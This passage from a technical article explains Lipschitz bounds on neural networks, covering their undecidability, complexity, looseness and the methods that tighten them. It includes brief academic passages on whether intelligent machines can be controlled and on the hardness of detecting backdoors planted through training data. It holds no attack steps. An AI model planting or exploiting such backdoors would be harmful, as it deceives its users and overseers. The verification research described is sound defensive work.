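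- For sequences that differ by insertions and deletions, it can be one minus the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the longer sequence. Deleting one vector from a sequence of ten distinct vectors gives a distance of 1 − 9/10 = 0.1.
- A combined measure charges a fixed cost for each insertion or deletion and the length of ‖u − v‖ for replacing u by v, and takes the cheapest way of turning one sequence into the other.

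Under each of them, robustness is a property of the function, so no algorithm can decide it for all RNN machines.

One weakness of this result as a statement about neural networks is that it does not depend on matrix multiplication. The counting instructions alone make the machine Turing-complete, and the hard half of the proof uses only those instructions. The result leaves open whether a plain recurrence, made only of matrix products and ReLUs, is equally hard to analyze.

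### Why a norm check is still possible

A norm bound can be computed from a network's weights in finite time, and it proves a property of the function the network computes. This is compatible with Rice's theorem.

1. If the entries of W and the number c are fractions, an algorithm can decide whether the spectral norm of W is at most c. The condition is that ‖Wx‖² ≤ c²‖x‖² for every x, which is the same as xᵀ(c²I − WᵀW)x ≥ 0 for every x. Mathematicians call a matrix with this property positive semidefinite, and a form of Gaussian elimination tests for it with finitely many exact operations. For diag(3, 1) and c = 3, the matrix to test is diag(0, 8), which passes. For c = 2.9, it is diag(−0.59, 7.41), which fails.
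2. If every layer passes with its own limit, the product of the limits bounds the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. "The Lipschitz constant is at most 9" is an extensional property.
3. So a check that always halts can prove an extensional property for every network that passes.
4. Rice's theorem rules out a check that always halts, is sound and is also complete. The norm check isn't complete. If a network fails, its Lipschitz constant may still be small.

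The small network can pass with limits whose product is 3 if its weight matrices are diag(3, 3) and the identity. Using diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) instead gives the same function, but the network then fails for any such limits.

For programs in general, that unequal treatment is unavoidable. If a check always halts and approves some programs but not others, then being approved by it is a decidable, nontrivial property of programs. By Rice's theorem, such a property can't be extensional. The check must therefore depend on how a program is written, and there must be two programs that compute the same function, of which it approves only one.

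Software analysts make the same trade when they use abstract interpretation, a standard method that replaces a program's behavior, which is often undecidable, with a decidable approximation (*Elusive but Coverable*, 2026). Dantsin and Wolpert likewise note that their theorem does not rule out algorithms that test restricted classes of networks, just as similar results about ordinary programs haven't stopped people from building verified software.

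Alfonseca et al. (2021) argued that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, since a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding this isn't necessarily impossible. Both papers are about arbitrary machines. Someone who builds a network has an easier task, because they can choose the weights so that the network passes the check.

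### A recurrent network that forgets where it started

Recurrent networks are a good test of this argument, since they can run for any number of steps. Consider one that updates its state h by

h ← ReLU(Wh + Ux + b),

where x is the current input. Start two copies in different states and give them the same inputs. The terms Ux and b are the same in both copies, so they drop out of the difference. ReLU never widens a gap, so each step multiplies the distance between the two states by at most ‖W‖.

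If ‖W‖ = 0.9, at most 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of the original distance is left after 50 steps, and the two runs keep converging with every further step. Such an update is called contracting. Checking that ‖W‖ is below 1 therefore proves convergence for every input sequence, however long.

The threshold depends on the activation function. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, require ‖W‖ to be below 1 divided by the activation's Lipschitz constant. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, so ‖W‖ must be below 4, as *Convergence of Online Adaptive and Recurrent Optimization Algorithms* (2020) points out. If the update contains several layers, the product bound replaces the single norm. *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing* (2020) applies the product bound to networks that carry information from one video frame to the next and have convolutions and ReLUs in the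 update.

#### A stable network that fails

Now let W be the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Its spectral norm is 2, so the check fails. But the second coordinate of the new state doesn't depend on the old state, and the first depends only on the old second coordinate. So the two copies agree in their second coordinate after one step and in both coordinates after two.

Without the ReLU, the recurrence is stable exactly when some power of its matrix has norm below 1, and this case passes that test because W² is zero. With the ReLU, a matrix can pass the test and still be unstable. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (−1, −2) also has a square of zero. It sends (1, 0) to (2, −1), which ReLU turns into (2, 0), and the next steps give (4, 0) and (8, 0). A copy that starts at zero and receives no input stays at zero, so the gap between the two doubles at every step. In the linear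 recurrence, the −1 would have canceled the growth at the next step, but ReLU removes it. The matrix has norm 5, so the norm check correctly does not certify it.

Measuring distance differently is a better way to recognize that the matrix is harmless. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example of a matrix that fails Miller and Hardt's condition because its largest singular value is 1.44. If lengths are computed with the square of the second coordinate weighted ten times as heavily as the square of the first, every step shrinks the distance between any two states, which proves that the system is contracting.

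The same coordinate weights work for the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). A difference (a, b) has weighted length √(a² + 10b²), which is at least 3.16|b|. After one step its weighted length is at most 2|b|, which is at most about 0.63 times the original length. ReLU preserves this bound because it doesn't enlarge the difference in any coordinate. Weighting the coordinates amounts to rescaling the hidden units, so the check again fails for one version of a network and succeeds for an equivalent one.

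#### An undecidable question about matrices

No method of choosing a norm can identify every stable network, as a result about a simple recurrence shows. The recurrence starts from any vector x and repeatedly replaces x with sat(Ax), where sat clips each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. Computing sat takes only two ReLUs per coordinate, because sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix A with rational entries, whether this recurrence is stable, meaning that all runs converge to zero and runs starting near zero stay near it. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, builds on their theorem to prove the same for model predictive control, a widely used industrial method that solves a small optimization problem at every step. Löfberg also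 recounts that stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise linear recurrences with only three coordinates.

This is stronger evidence about neural networks than the theorem on RNN machines, because the recurrence has no counting instructions or registers. If ‖A‖ is below 1, each step shrinks every state toward zero by at least a fixed factor, so the recurrence is stable. The norm check therefore settles infinitely many cases. But no algorithm can decide stability for every matrix, so any sound check that always halts must miss some stable matrices, even if it searches for the best norm.

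### Feed-forward networks can be decided, at a price

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to feed-forward networks, which are most of the networks that people certify. The theorem applies only to a class of programs that can compute every computable function, whereas a feed-forward network with fixed weights has a fixed number of layers and always finishes.

For ReLU networks with rational weights, algorithms can decide whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given value. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a direct method for networks with one output. It goes through the network layer by layer, keeping a list of the regions on which the network so far is linear and the linear formula for each. The ReLUs in the next layer cut each region into smaller ones, and the method discards the empty pieces. After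 the last layer, the steepest formula on the list gives the Lipschitz constant. The same idea works for the small network, whose four regions have Jacobians with norms 3, 3, 3 and 0, so its constant is 3.

This method is slow because the list is long. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per layer, the running time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d). For three layers, 100 units per layer and 784 inputs, this is 10^3136. Froese and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case under the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve.

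#### How hard exact and approximate answers are

Scaman and Virmaux show that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even when the network has only two weight matrices. They do this by reducing a known hard problem, minimizing a concave quadratic function over a cube, to computing the constant. Their proof measures distance by Euclidean length. Froese and colleagues extend the result to the other common measures, including the sum of the coordinates' absolute values and the largest absolute value.

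Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove, again under the exponential time hypothesis, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, where d is the size of the network's description and c is any positive number. The error factor such an algorithm can guarantee must therefore grow almost in proportion to the network's size. Their theorem covers changes measured by the largest absolute value of any coordinate or by the sum of the coordinates' absolute values.

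The product of the largest row sums, a layer-by-layer bound, takes very little time to compute, so on some networks it must be too large by nearly that factor. A better formula could be accurate on more networks, but no fast formula can be accurate on all of them. These worst-case results don't show how large the error is on trained networks.

#### Questions beyond the Lipschitz constant

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains why many questions about fixed ReLU networks are decidable. Everything such a network computes can be described by a formula that only adds variables, multiplies them by constants and compares the results. A question about the network's behavior then becomes a statement that begins with phrases like "for all inputs" or "there is an input". Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding such a statement depends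 on how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. The resulting levels of difficulty form the polynomial hierarchy, with NP and co-NP on the first level.

Two ReLU networks compute the same function if their outputs agree on every input. Checking this is co-NP-complete, so an algorithm can decide it from the networks' weights, although the same question is undecidable for programs in general. Wurm places several security questions at the same level of complexity, including whether a network's output reveals a private part of its input.

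Finding a backdoor is harder than checking robustness. A backdoor is a hidden response to some trigger, planted through the training data. To find one, we must decide whether any trigger works for all inputs of some kind. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the trigger comes from a finite set of patterns. A polynomial number of robustness checks can't solve it unless the hierarchy collapses, which few experts expect.

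Some questions treat the weights as unknown, for example whether a fault in the computer's memory could push the network into an unsafe state. The formula then multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, which makes it nonlinear. Wurm shows that these questions are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Algorithms exist for that problem, so these questions are still decidable.

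For feed-forward networks, a norm bound only saves computing time, since an algorithm could find the exact answer if it ran long enough.

### Networks applied over and over

Undecidability returns when a fixed network repeatedly processes its own output with no limit on the number of steps. This happens, for example, when a network controls a machine and the machine's next state becomes the network's next input.

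Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that a very narrow network is enough. For any Turing machine, they construct a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer that carries out the machine's computation when applied repeatedly. They then ask whether some starting point in a given box ever leads to a state in another given box. The answer depends on the time limit:

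| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T steps, with cost measured against T itself | NP-complete |
| T steps, with cost measured against the number of digits in T | NEXP-complete, provably harder than anything in NP |
| no limit | undecidable |

Like the recurrence with clipping, this construction uses only affine maps and ReLUs. It also shows how the undecidable cases depend on increasing distances. The network stores the symbols on the Turing machine's tape as the digits of a number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. To move to the next symbol, it multiplies the number by 4. Two tapes that differ only in their fiftieth symbol start out 2·4⁻⁵⁰ apart, and the network has to magnify this gap to distinguish the two symbols, which a network that never increases distances can't do.

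Bournez and colleagues believe that the question becomes easier if the spectral norm is at most 1, but they leave the proof open. If the bound is strictly below 1, a short argument covers most cases. Suppose the bound is 0.9 and the network maps the four-dimensional unit cube into itself. Then the network leaves exactly one state unchanged, and every run converges to it. Points in the cube are at most 2 apart, so after 50 steps every run is within about 0.01 of that state. If the target box is further than this from the state, a run can reach the box only in the first 50 steps, and checking those steps is a question about a feed-forward network. If the state is outside the box but closer, more steps have to be checked. If the state is in the interior of the box, every run eventually enters the box. The argument fails only if the state lies exactly on the edge of the box.

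When the norm is exactly 1, runs do not always converge. For example, the map that replaces each coordinate x with 1 − x preserves all distances, and every starting point except the center of the cube alternates between two points forever.

All these undecidability results assume exact fractions of unlimited length. A real computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits. A recurrent network whose state consists of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 different states, so without new inputs it must eventually repeat one. In principle, one could answer any question about its runs by following each run until it repeats a state. But 2^3200 has 964 digits, so in practice a contraction check on the weights is far more useful than an exhaustive search.

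## How far the bound lies above the true sensitivity

At the input (1, −0.8), the small network outputs (3, 0), so class 1 leads by 3. The nearest point at which it loses that lead is (0, −0.8), where both logits are zero, at a distance of exactly 1. With the product bound of 9, the certified radius is only 0.236. Better constants recover part of the difference:

| Constant used | Limit on how fast the lead can change | Certified radius |
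|---|---|---|
| product bound | 9√2 ≈ 12.73 | 0.236 |
| true global constant | 3√2 ≈ 4.24 | 0.707 |
| local constant of the lead on the ball of radius 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 |
| none (true distance) | – | 1 |

Replacing the product bound with the true global constant triples the certified radius. Using the local constant increases it a little more, to 0.8. Throughout the ball of radius 0.8, the second hidden unit is off and only the first coordinate affects the lead, so the local constant is 3. That constant would give a radius of 1, but any larger ball contains points where both units are on and the constant is again 4.24.

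The last gap, between the radius that a local constant certifies and the true distance to a changed prediction, is small here but can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a class leads by 1 + 10·ReLU(x) − 0.1·ReLU(−x), and the input is x = 0. The lead rises steeply to the right of 0 and falls slowly to the left, reaching zero only at x = −10. The Lipschitz constant measures steepness in all directions, including those in which the lead grows, so it is 10 on every interval around 0. The certified radius is therefore 0.1, a hundredth of the true distance.

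Exact algorithms exist for both the global and the local Lipschitz constant, so a better calculation can close the first two gaps. Closing the third requires searching directly for the nearest input with a different prediction instead of using a Lipschitz constant.

### Measured gaps

Nobody can compute the true Lipschitz constant of a large network, so researchers bound it from above and below. Khromov and Singh use the product bound as the upper limit and the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian across sampled training inputs as the lower limit. They studied networks trained in the usual way, without trying to keep the bound small.

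The product bound for their toy classifier on a square is 389.1. The classifier's steepness reached 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in the dense sample, so the bound is about 2.7 times the densely sampled value.

For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet, the two limits are about 40 orders of magnitude apart. This figure comes from 200,000 images and three training runs. Even before training, the product bound was around 10²⁷. If the bound were too large by a factor of 6.3 at each of the 50 layers, the total gap would be about 10⁴⁰.

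Part of such a gap could arise because the sample misses the steepest places, which would make the lower limit too low. To test this, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms for the smaller ResNet18 and blended them into a million new images. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. In other experiments, adversarially altered images and inputs unlike the training data raised the sampled maximum only slightly. So the sampled value probably describes the network well near realistic images, and nearly all of the 40 orders of magnitude probably come from the upper bound being too high.

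With only two inputs, a fine grid comes close to the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a randomly generated smooth function of two variables:

| Weight matrices | Product bound | Steepest grid point | Steepest data point | Product bound ÷ grid value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 4.36 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 6.77 | 19 |
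| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 5.4 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 10.04 | 1,126 |

Between four and seven layers, the measured steepness hardly changes, while the product bound grows ninefold.

#### Why a sampled value certifies nothing

In the ten-layer network, the largest steepness at any data point is 10.04, but the grid contains a point with 17.1. Both values are only lower bounds on the true constant, so using 10.04 in the formula for the certified radius would give radii at least 1.7 times larger than the true constant supports. The prediction might still be stable within such a radius, but the calculation wouldn't prove it.

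Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, reports a product bound of 2,041.6 for a handwritten-digit classifier and a tighter bound of 800.5. The largest ratio of output change to input change over pairs of test images was 18.9. This ratio is only a weak lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, though Bose calls it the actual constant. It is weak because images of two different digits lie far apart, so the ratio is an average slope along a long line that may include much steeper stretches. In a second experiment, the largest ratio rose from 20.6 with batches of 50 images to 27.9 with batches of 5,000.

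#### What a large bound does to a certificate

For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 36.2 million. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, the smallest possible change to an image has a length of about 0.0039, so a smaller certified radius covers only the original image. This bound can certify a radius of 0.0039 only if the network's two highest logits differ by at least about 200,000.

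### Why the product overshoots

#### Directions that don't line up

The small network's bound is too large because W₁ stretches the first coordinate and W₂ stretches the second. For deeper networks, Scaman and Virmaux note that the bound is exact only if every activation layer maps the direction one matrix stretched most to the direction the next matrix stretches most.

Scaman and Virmaux also estimate how loose the product bound is when these directions are random. Let u be the unit vector along which one layer's output is longest, and v the unit vector that the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs between them can keep or delete each coordinate. The pattern that preserves the most stretch keeps only the coordinates where u and v have the same sign, and the share preserved is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ over those coordinates. In high dimensions this sum approaches 1/π ≈ 0.32. So if each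 matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, every activation layer makes the product bound about π times too large. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its bound is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. Scaman and Virmaux regard this as a best case for how much a method that tracks directions could tighten the bound, since real matrices often stretch several directions strongly and training may align the directions of adjacent layers.

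Kuang and colleagues prove a related result for networks without activations. If a network's square weight matrices multiply to the identity, its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound equals 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. For example, a network that applies diag(10, 1) and then diag(0.1, 1) returns its input unchanged, but its product bound is 10.

#### ReLUs that stay off

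A unit that is off for every input passes no change on, but its weights still count toward the product. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is one million.

Whether a unit affects the output can also depend on the values of earlier units. Consider 10⁶·ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)), where z is the value of an earlier unit. This function has slope −10⁶ for z between 0 and 1 and is constant elsewhere. If z is always above 1, the output never changes. But ruling out the steep part requires knowing which values z can take, which is itself a hard problem in a deep network.

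#### Biases

Biases don't appear in the product bound, although they determine where each ReLU switches on. Kuang and colleagues use this fact to construct networks for which no method based on the weight matrices alone can give a good bound.

In a network with one input, x, 100 hidden units each compute ReLU(x + bias), and the output adds them with alternating signs. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √100 = 10, so the product bound is 100 whatever the biases are. If every bias is 1, the units cancel in pairs and the output is always zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half of the units switch on at x = −1 and the other half at x = 1. Between these points only the first half is active, so the output changes 50 times as fast as the input.

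The two networks have identical weight matrices, so a method that ignores biases must give both the same bound. This bound must be at least 50 to be sound for the second network. The first network's Lipschitz constant is 0, so the ratio of the bound to the true constant is infinite, and more computing time cannot reduce it.

The bound can be far too large even when the units cancel only approximately. Kuang and colleagues give a similar construction with tanh, in which each pair of units computes tanh(x) − tanh(x + t). With 50 pairs and t = 0.01, the true constant is about 0.38, while the product bound is again 100. The excess can grow in proportion to the number of units in a layer, and in a deep network it can multiply from layer to layer.

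#### Badly scaled hidden units

Rescaling a ReLU network's hidden units can raise the product bound without limit while leaving the function unchanged, as in the version of the small network with a bound of 9,000. Unlike the other causes of the gap, this one takes fairly little compute to reduce, because a search over scalings needs only the weight matrices and their norms.

### How depth multiplies the error

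For random matrices, both the product bound and the true sensitivity have simple formulas. A large n × n matrix whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/n leaves the length of a typical vector almost unchanged. But its spectral norm is close to 2, because it stretches vectors in a few directions much more than average.

Now apply L such matrices in a row, without activations. According to a standard result in random matrix theory, the spectral norm of their product approaches

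√((L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L)

as n grows. One matrix gives 2, as it should. Ten give √(11¹¹/10¹⁰) ≈ 5.3, while the product of their ten norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about 192 times as much. With 50 matrices, the true norm is about 11.7 and the product of the norms is about 10¹⁵.

The formula comes from averaging powers of the squared singular values. For large n, the average of their k-th powers is the Fuss–Catalan number

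C((L + 1)k, k) / (Lk + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. As k grows, the largest singular value dominates the average, so the k-th root of this number approaches the square of the spectral norm. Stirling's approximation for factorials then gives the limit (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. For a single matrix, the averages are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on. The ratio between neighbors approaches 4, which is the square of 2.

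The true norm grows only like the square root of the depth, because a vector that one matrix has stretched by 2 comes out in a direction unrelated to the one the next matrix stretches most. The product bound doubles with every layer because it assumes that every matrix stretches its input by the full factor of 2. ReLUs between the matrices would remove part of the signal but can also undo a cancellation, so the true constant of a random ReLU network may be higher or lower than this formula gives.

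### What more computation recovers

#### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's improvement, SeqLip, handles neighboring matrices together. It writes each matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and a second rotation, and divides the stretch between the activation layers on either side. For each activation layer, it then searches for the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm, and it multiplies these norms to get the bound.

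The small network has only one activation layer, with four activation patterns. The largest norm among them is 3, so SeqLip is exact. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, SeqLip lowers the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still 144 times the grid value.

A layer of 20 units has about a million patterns, few enough to try them all. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux improve the pattern step by step and stop when they find nothing better. This search can miss the worst pattern, so its result may be too low. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE*, leave SeqLip out of their comparisons because it isn't a true upper bound. That objection applies only to the step-by-step search. On AlexNet, the step-by-step version gave 5.45 million, about a sixth of the product bound.

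#### Semidefinite programs

The product bound relies on the fact that ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. ReLU's output also never falls when its input rises, so its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. The distance condition alone would allow slopes as low as −1. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and coworkers introduced in 2019, uses the narrower range.

Take the function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), which equals ReLU(x) and so has a true constant of 1. Its product bound is √13·√2 ≈ 5.1. Suppose x changes by t, and let a and b be the resulting changes in ReLU(3x) and ReLU(2x). Then a lies between 0 and 3t, so a² − 3at ≤ 0. Likewise, b lies between 0 and 2t, so b² − 2bt ≤ 0. The change in the output is a − b, and multiplying out confirms that

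(a − b)² = 9t² + 2(a² − 3at) + 3(b² − 2bt) − (a + b − 3t)² − b².

Every term after 9t² is zero or negative. The output therefore changes by at most 3 times the change in x.

The multipliers 2 and 3 are the hard part to find. LipSDP searches for one such number per hidden unit, so that the remainder is minus a sum of squares. This means that a certain large matrix must be positive semidefinite. A search under this kind of condition is called a semidefinite program, and general-purpose solvers can handle it if the matrix isn't too large.

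LipSDP's bound of 3 is tighter than 5.1 but still above the true constant of 1. Both units switch on at x = 0, but the slope condition treats them separately, as if one could be on while the other was off.

Xu and Sivaranjani compare versions of LipSDP with different numbers of multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron has one per unit, as in the example. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser. LipSDP-Network adds conditions that link pairs of units, but Xu and Sivaranjani cite a published counterexample showing that its result isn't always an upper bound, so it isn't suitable for certificates.

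#### ECLipsE

LipSDP's matrix grows with the total number of hidden units. For n hidden layers with m units each, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that computation time grows roughly as n⁴m⁴. Their algorithm, ECLipsE, instead solves a sequence of small problems, one per layer, which reduces the growth to roughly nm⁴.

ECLipsE carries a matrix from layer to layer. This matrix defines a weighted length, in which some directions count more than others. At each layer, the algorithm chooses new weights so that the weighted distance between any two runs of the network can't increase. At the last layer, it converts the weighted length back into an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The matrix keeps some of the information about directions that the product bound loses by reducing each layer to a single number. The ECLipsE-Fast variant computes the weights with a formula instead of a semidefinite program, which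 takes about nm³ operations.

The small network is simple enough to work out all of these bounds by hand:

| Method | Bound on the small network |
|---|---|
| product bound | 9 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 6.55 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 5 |
| SeqLip | 3 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3 |
| ECLipsE | 3 |
| true constant | 3 |

LipSDP-Layer's bound is too high because of how the weights are scaled. If the same function is written with the weight matrices diag(3, 3) and the identity, LipSDP-Layer also gives 3. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling doesn't affect LipSDP-Neuron, since each unit's multiplier can compensate for it.

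Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on networks with random weights, four inputs and one output. With 20 layers of 80 units, ECLipsE took 28 seconds and gave a bound 76.5% as large as the product bound. LipSDP-Neuron gave almost exactly the same value but took 303 seconds. ECLipsE-Fast took 0.05 seconds and gave 88% of the product bound. With 100 layers, ECLipsE gave 56% in under three minutes, while LipSDP didn't finish within the 15-minute limit.

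These savings are modest. The product bound is already 192 times too large for ten Gaussian matrices, so reducing it by less than half over 100 random layers probably leaves most of the excess.

#### A comparison on handwritten digits

Kuang and colleagues also ran ECLipsE on the digit classifier whose product bound they had lowered by rescaling. They had trained this network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until it classified at least 97% of the test images correctly.

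| Method | Bound | Time | Gain in certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| product bound | 26.78 | – | – |
| product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 22% |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 50% |

Rescaling alone achieves 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. When Kuang and colleagues trained a network with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the difference between the two methods nearly disappeared. This suggests that much of a semidefinite program's improvement on a shallow network comes from correcting poor scaling, which simpler methods can also do.

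The bounds are a more reliable basis for comparison than the times, because Kuang and colleagues ran their own version of ECLipsE with a very strict numerical tolerance. Xu and Sivaranjani's implementation took about eight seconds on a random network with five layers of 100 units, although on a different computer. With a faster solver, ECLipsE might have little or no speed disadvantage at this size.

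Neither method uses the biases, so both give loose bounds for the network with 100 canceling units. Rescaling leaves its bound at 100, and no semidefinite program of this type can give a bound below 50. The true constant of the digit classifier is unknown, so the bound of 17.88 may still be far above it.

#### Exact methods

An exact method must account for the biases. Jordan and Dimakis do this with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and the constraints allow only on/off patterns that some input produces. On the network with 100 canceling units, such a program would find the correct constant, 0.

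The number of patterns can double with every added unit. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, judge that the approach takes a great deal of computation and is suitable only for very small networks. Kuang and colleagues mention a recent compromise by Biertümpfel and coworkers, who combine a semidefinite program with an exponential-time search to tighten the bound somewhat.

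#### Local bounds

Limiting the input to a small ball makes the problem easier, because many ReLUs can't switch within it. Avant and Morgansen identify the units that stay off with a short calculation. If the input moves by at most ε, the value entering a unit can rise by at most ε times the length of its row of weights. If the value would still be at or below zero after this rise, the unit is off throughout the ball and its row can't contribute to the layer's norm.

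At the input (1, −0.8), the small network's hidden units receive the values 3 and −0.8, and the rows of W₁ have lengths 3 and 1. On the ball of radius 0.8, the second value can rise to at most 0, so the second unit stays off. The second row of W₁ and the second column of W₂ then have no effect, which reduces the matrices to diag(3, 0) and diag(1, 0) and the product of their norms from 9 to 3. Biases enter this calculation through the starting values, so a local bound can avoid the failure that the construction causes in methods based on the weights alone.

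Avant and Morgansen refine the calculation by dividing the ball into smaller balls with the same center. If a unit can switch on only in the outer fifth of the radius, it counts only for that fifth. On networks as large as AlexNet, they found their bounds tighter than the product of spectral norms, especially for small changes to the input.

They also define the local constant by comparing each point of the ball only with the center, not with every other point, which is enough for a certificate. Under this definition, the lead of class 1 at (1, −0.8) has a constant of 3 even on the ball of radius 1, so the certified radius equals the true distance. But the definition doesn't help with a lead that rises steeply in one direction and falls slowly in the other, because it still counts the steep rise.

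Xu and Sivaranjani combine the local approach with semidefinite programs. In their later algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, each unit can have its own range of slopes. A ReLU that stays on throughout the region has a slope of 1, one that stays off has a slope of 0, and only units that might switch keep the full range from 0 to 1. The resulting bounds were much tighter than global ones, and Xu and Sivaranjani report that these bounds closely matched the robustness of the networks they tested.

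The advantage depends on the size of the region. Kuang and colleagues note that polynomial-time algorithms can compute the local constant as accurately as desired for small enough balls, but that methods that track the range of each unit become uninformative on large regions. The ball's radius must be at least the radius the certificate is meant to guarantee, and more units can switch on or off within a larger ball.

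## Training for large margins under a small bound

Training can produce a network for which even the easily computed product bound is small enough to be useful, whereas better calculations can only tighten the bound on an existing network.

Training has to raise the ratio of margin to bound. Shrinking the last layer after training lowers the margins and the bound by the same factor, so every certified radius stays the same.

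### Lipschitz-margin training

Training usually works by gradient descent, which moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on the training examples. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class.

Tsuzuku and colleagues keep this loss but apply it to altered logits. In their method, Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a radius ε, and each training step goes as follows:

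1. Run the network on a training image to get its logits.
2. Compute the bound L from the current weights. One round of power iteration per layer is enough, because the weights change little between steps and each round continues from the last vector.
3. Add √2·ε·L to every logit except the correct one.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the altered logits.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, counting their effect on L as well as on the logits.

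The added amount is the most by which an input change of length ε could narrow the gap between two logits. If the correct logit is still the highest after the addition, the certified radius is larger than ε.

At (1, 0.2) the small network's logits are 3 and 0.6, and class 1 is correct. For ε = 0.1, adding 1.27 to the rival logit raises it to 1.87, which is still below 3, so the input passes. For ε = 0.2, adding 2.55 raises it to 3.15, which is above 3, so the input fails. The cross-entropy is 0.09 for the original logits, 0.28 for ε = 0.1 and 0.77 for ε = 0.2.

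Changing the weights individually can turn this failure into a pass, though rescaling the last layer can't. Suppose a training step changes only the four nonzero weights, moving each by 0.1 times the derivative of the correct logit's lead over the raised rival with respect to that weight. With ε = 0.2, the matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) become roughly diag(3.02, 0.94) and diag(1.3, 2.9). The margin rises from 2.4 to 3.38 and the product bound falls from 9 to 8.73. The certified radius therefore grows from 0.189 to roughly 0.27, which exceeds ε, so the input passes.

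Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the full addition could make training unstable. They therefore raise ε gradually over the first five passes through the data, and they never add more than the correct logit's current lead. A misclassified image gets no addition, so the network first has to learn to classify it. If ε is extremely large, the best solution is a network that ignores its input, since a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

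#### What it achieved in 2018

The first test used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on images of 28 by 28 pixels. The median certified radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with Lipschitz-margin training. The larger radius exceeds the distance an image moves when one pixel changes from black to white, so for over half of the test images, no attack that alters a single pixel can succeed. DeepFool, an attack that looks for a nearby misclassified point, found one for the ordinary network at a median distance of 0.97.

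The bound also became much tighter, falling from about 40 times the largest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues found by sampling in the ordinary network to 1.4 times in the new one. DeepFool succeeded at a median of 1.72 times the certified radius. An attack can miss the nearest misclassified point, so the true ratio may be smaller.

The guarantee was weaker when the size of a perturbation was measured by its largest change to any pixel. A Euclidean radius of 1.02 covers changes of only up to 0.036 if every pixel can change. Kolter and Wong had guaranteed robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images on the same architecture, though their method needed much more computation.

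The second test used a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With ε = 0.01, the median certified radius was above 0.029, and accuracy was 96.4%, about two points lower than with ordinary training. Tsuzuku and colleagues then replaced some convolutions with average pooling and raised ε to 0.1. The median radius rose above 0.08, enough to cover changing 400 input values by one brightness level each, but accuracy dropped to 86%.

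### Small weights and hard examples are not enough

Weight decay, the most common way to keep weights small, multiplies every weight by a number just below one at each training step. Shrinking all four weights of the small network by 10% lowers both the margin and the bound by 19%, so the radius doesn't change.

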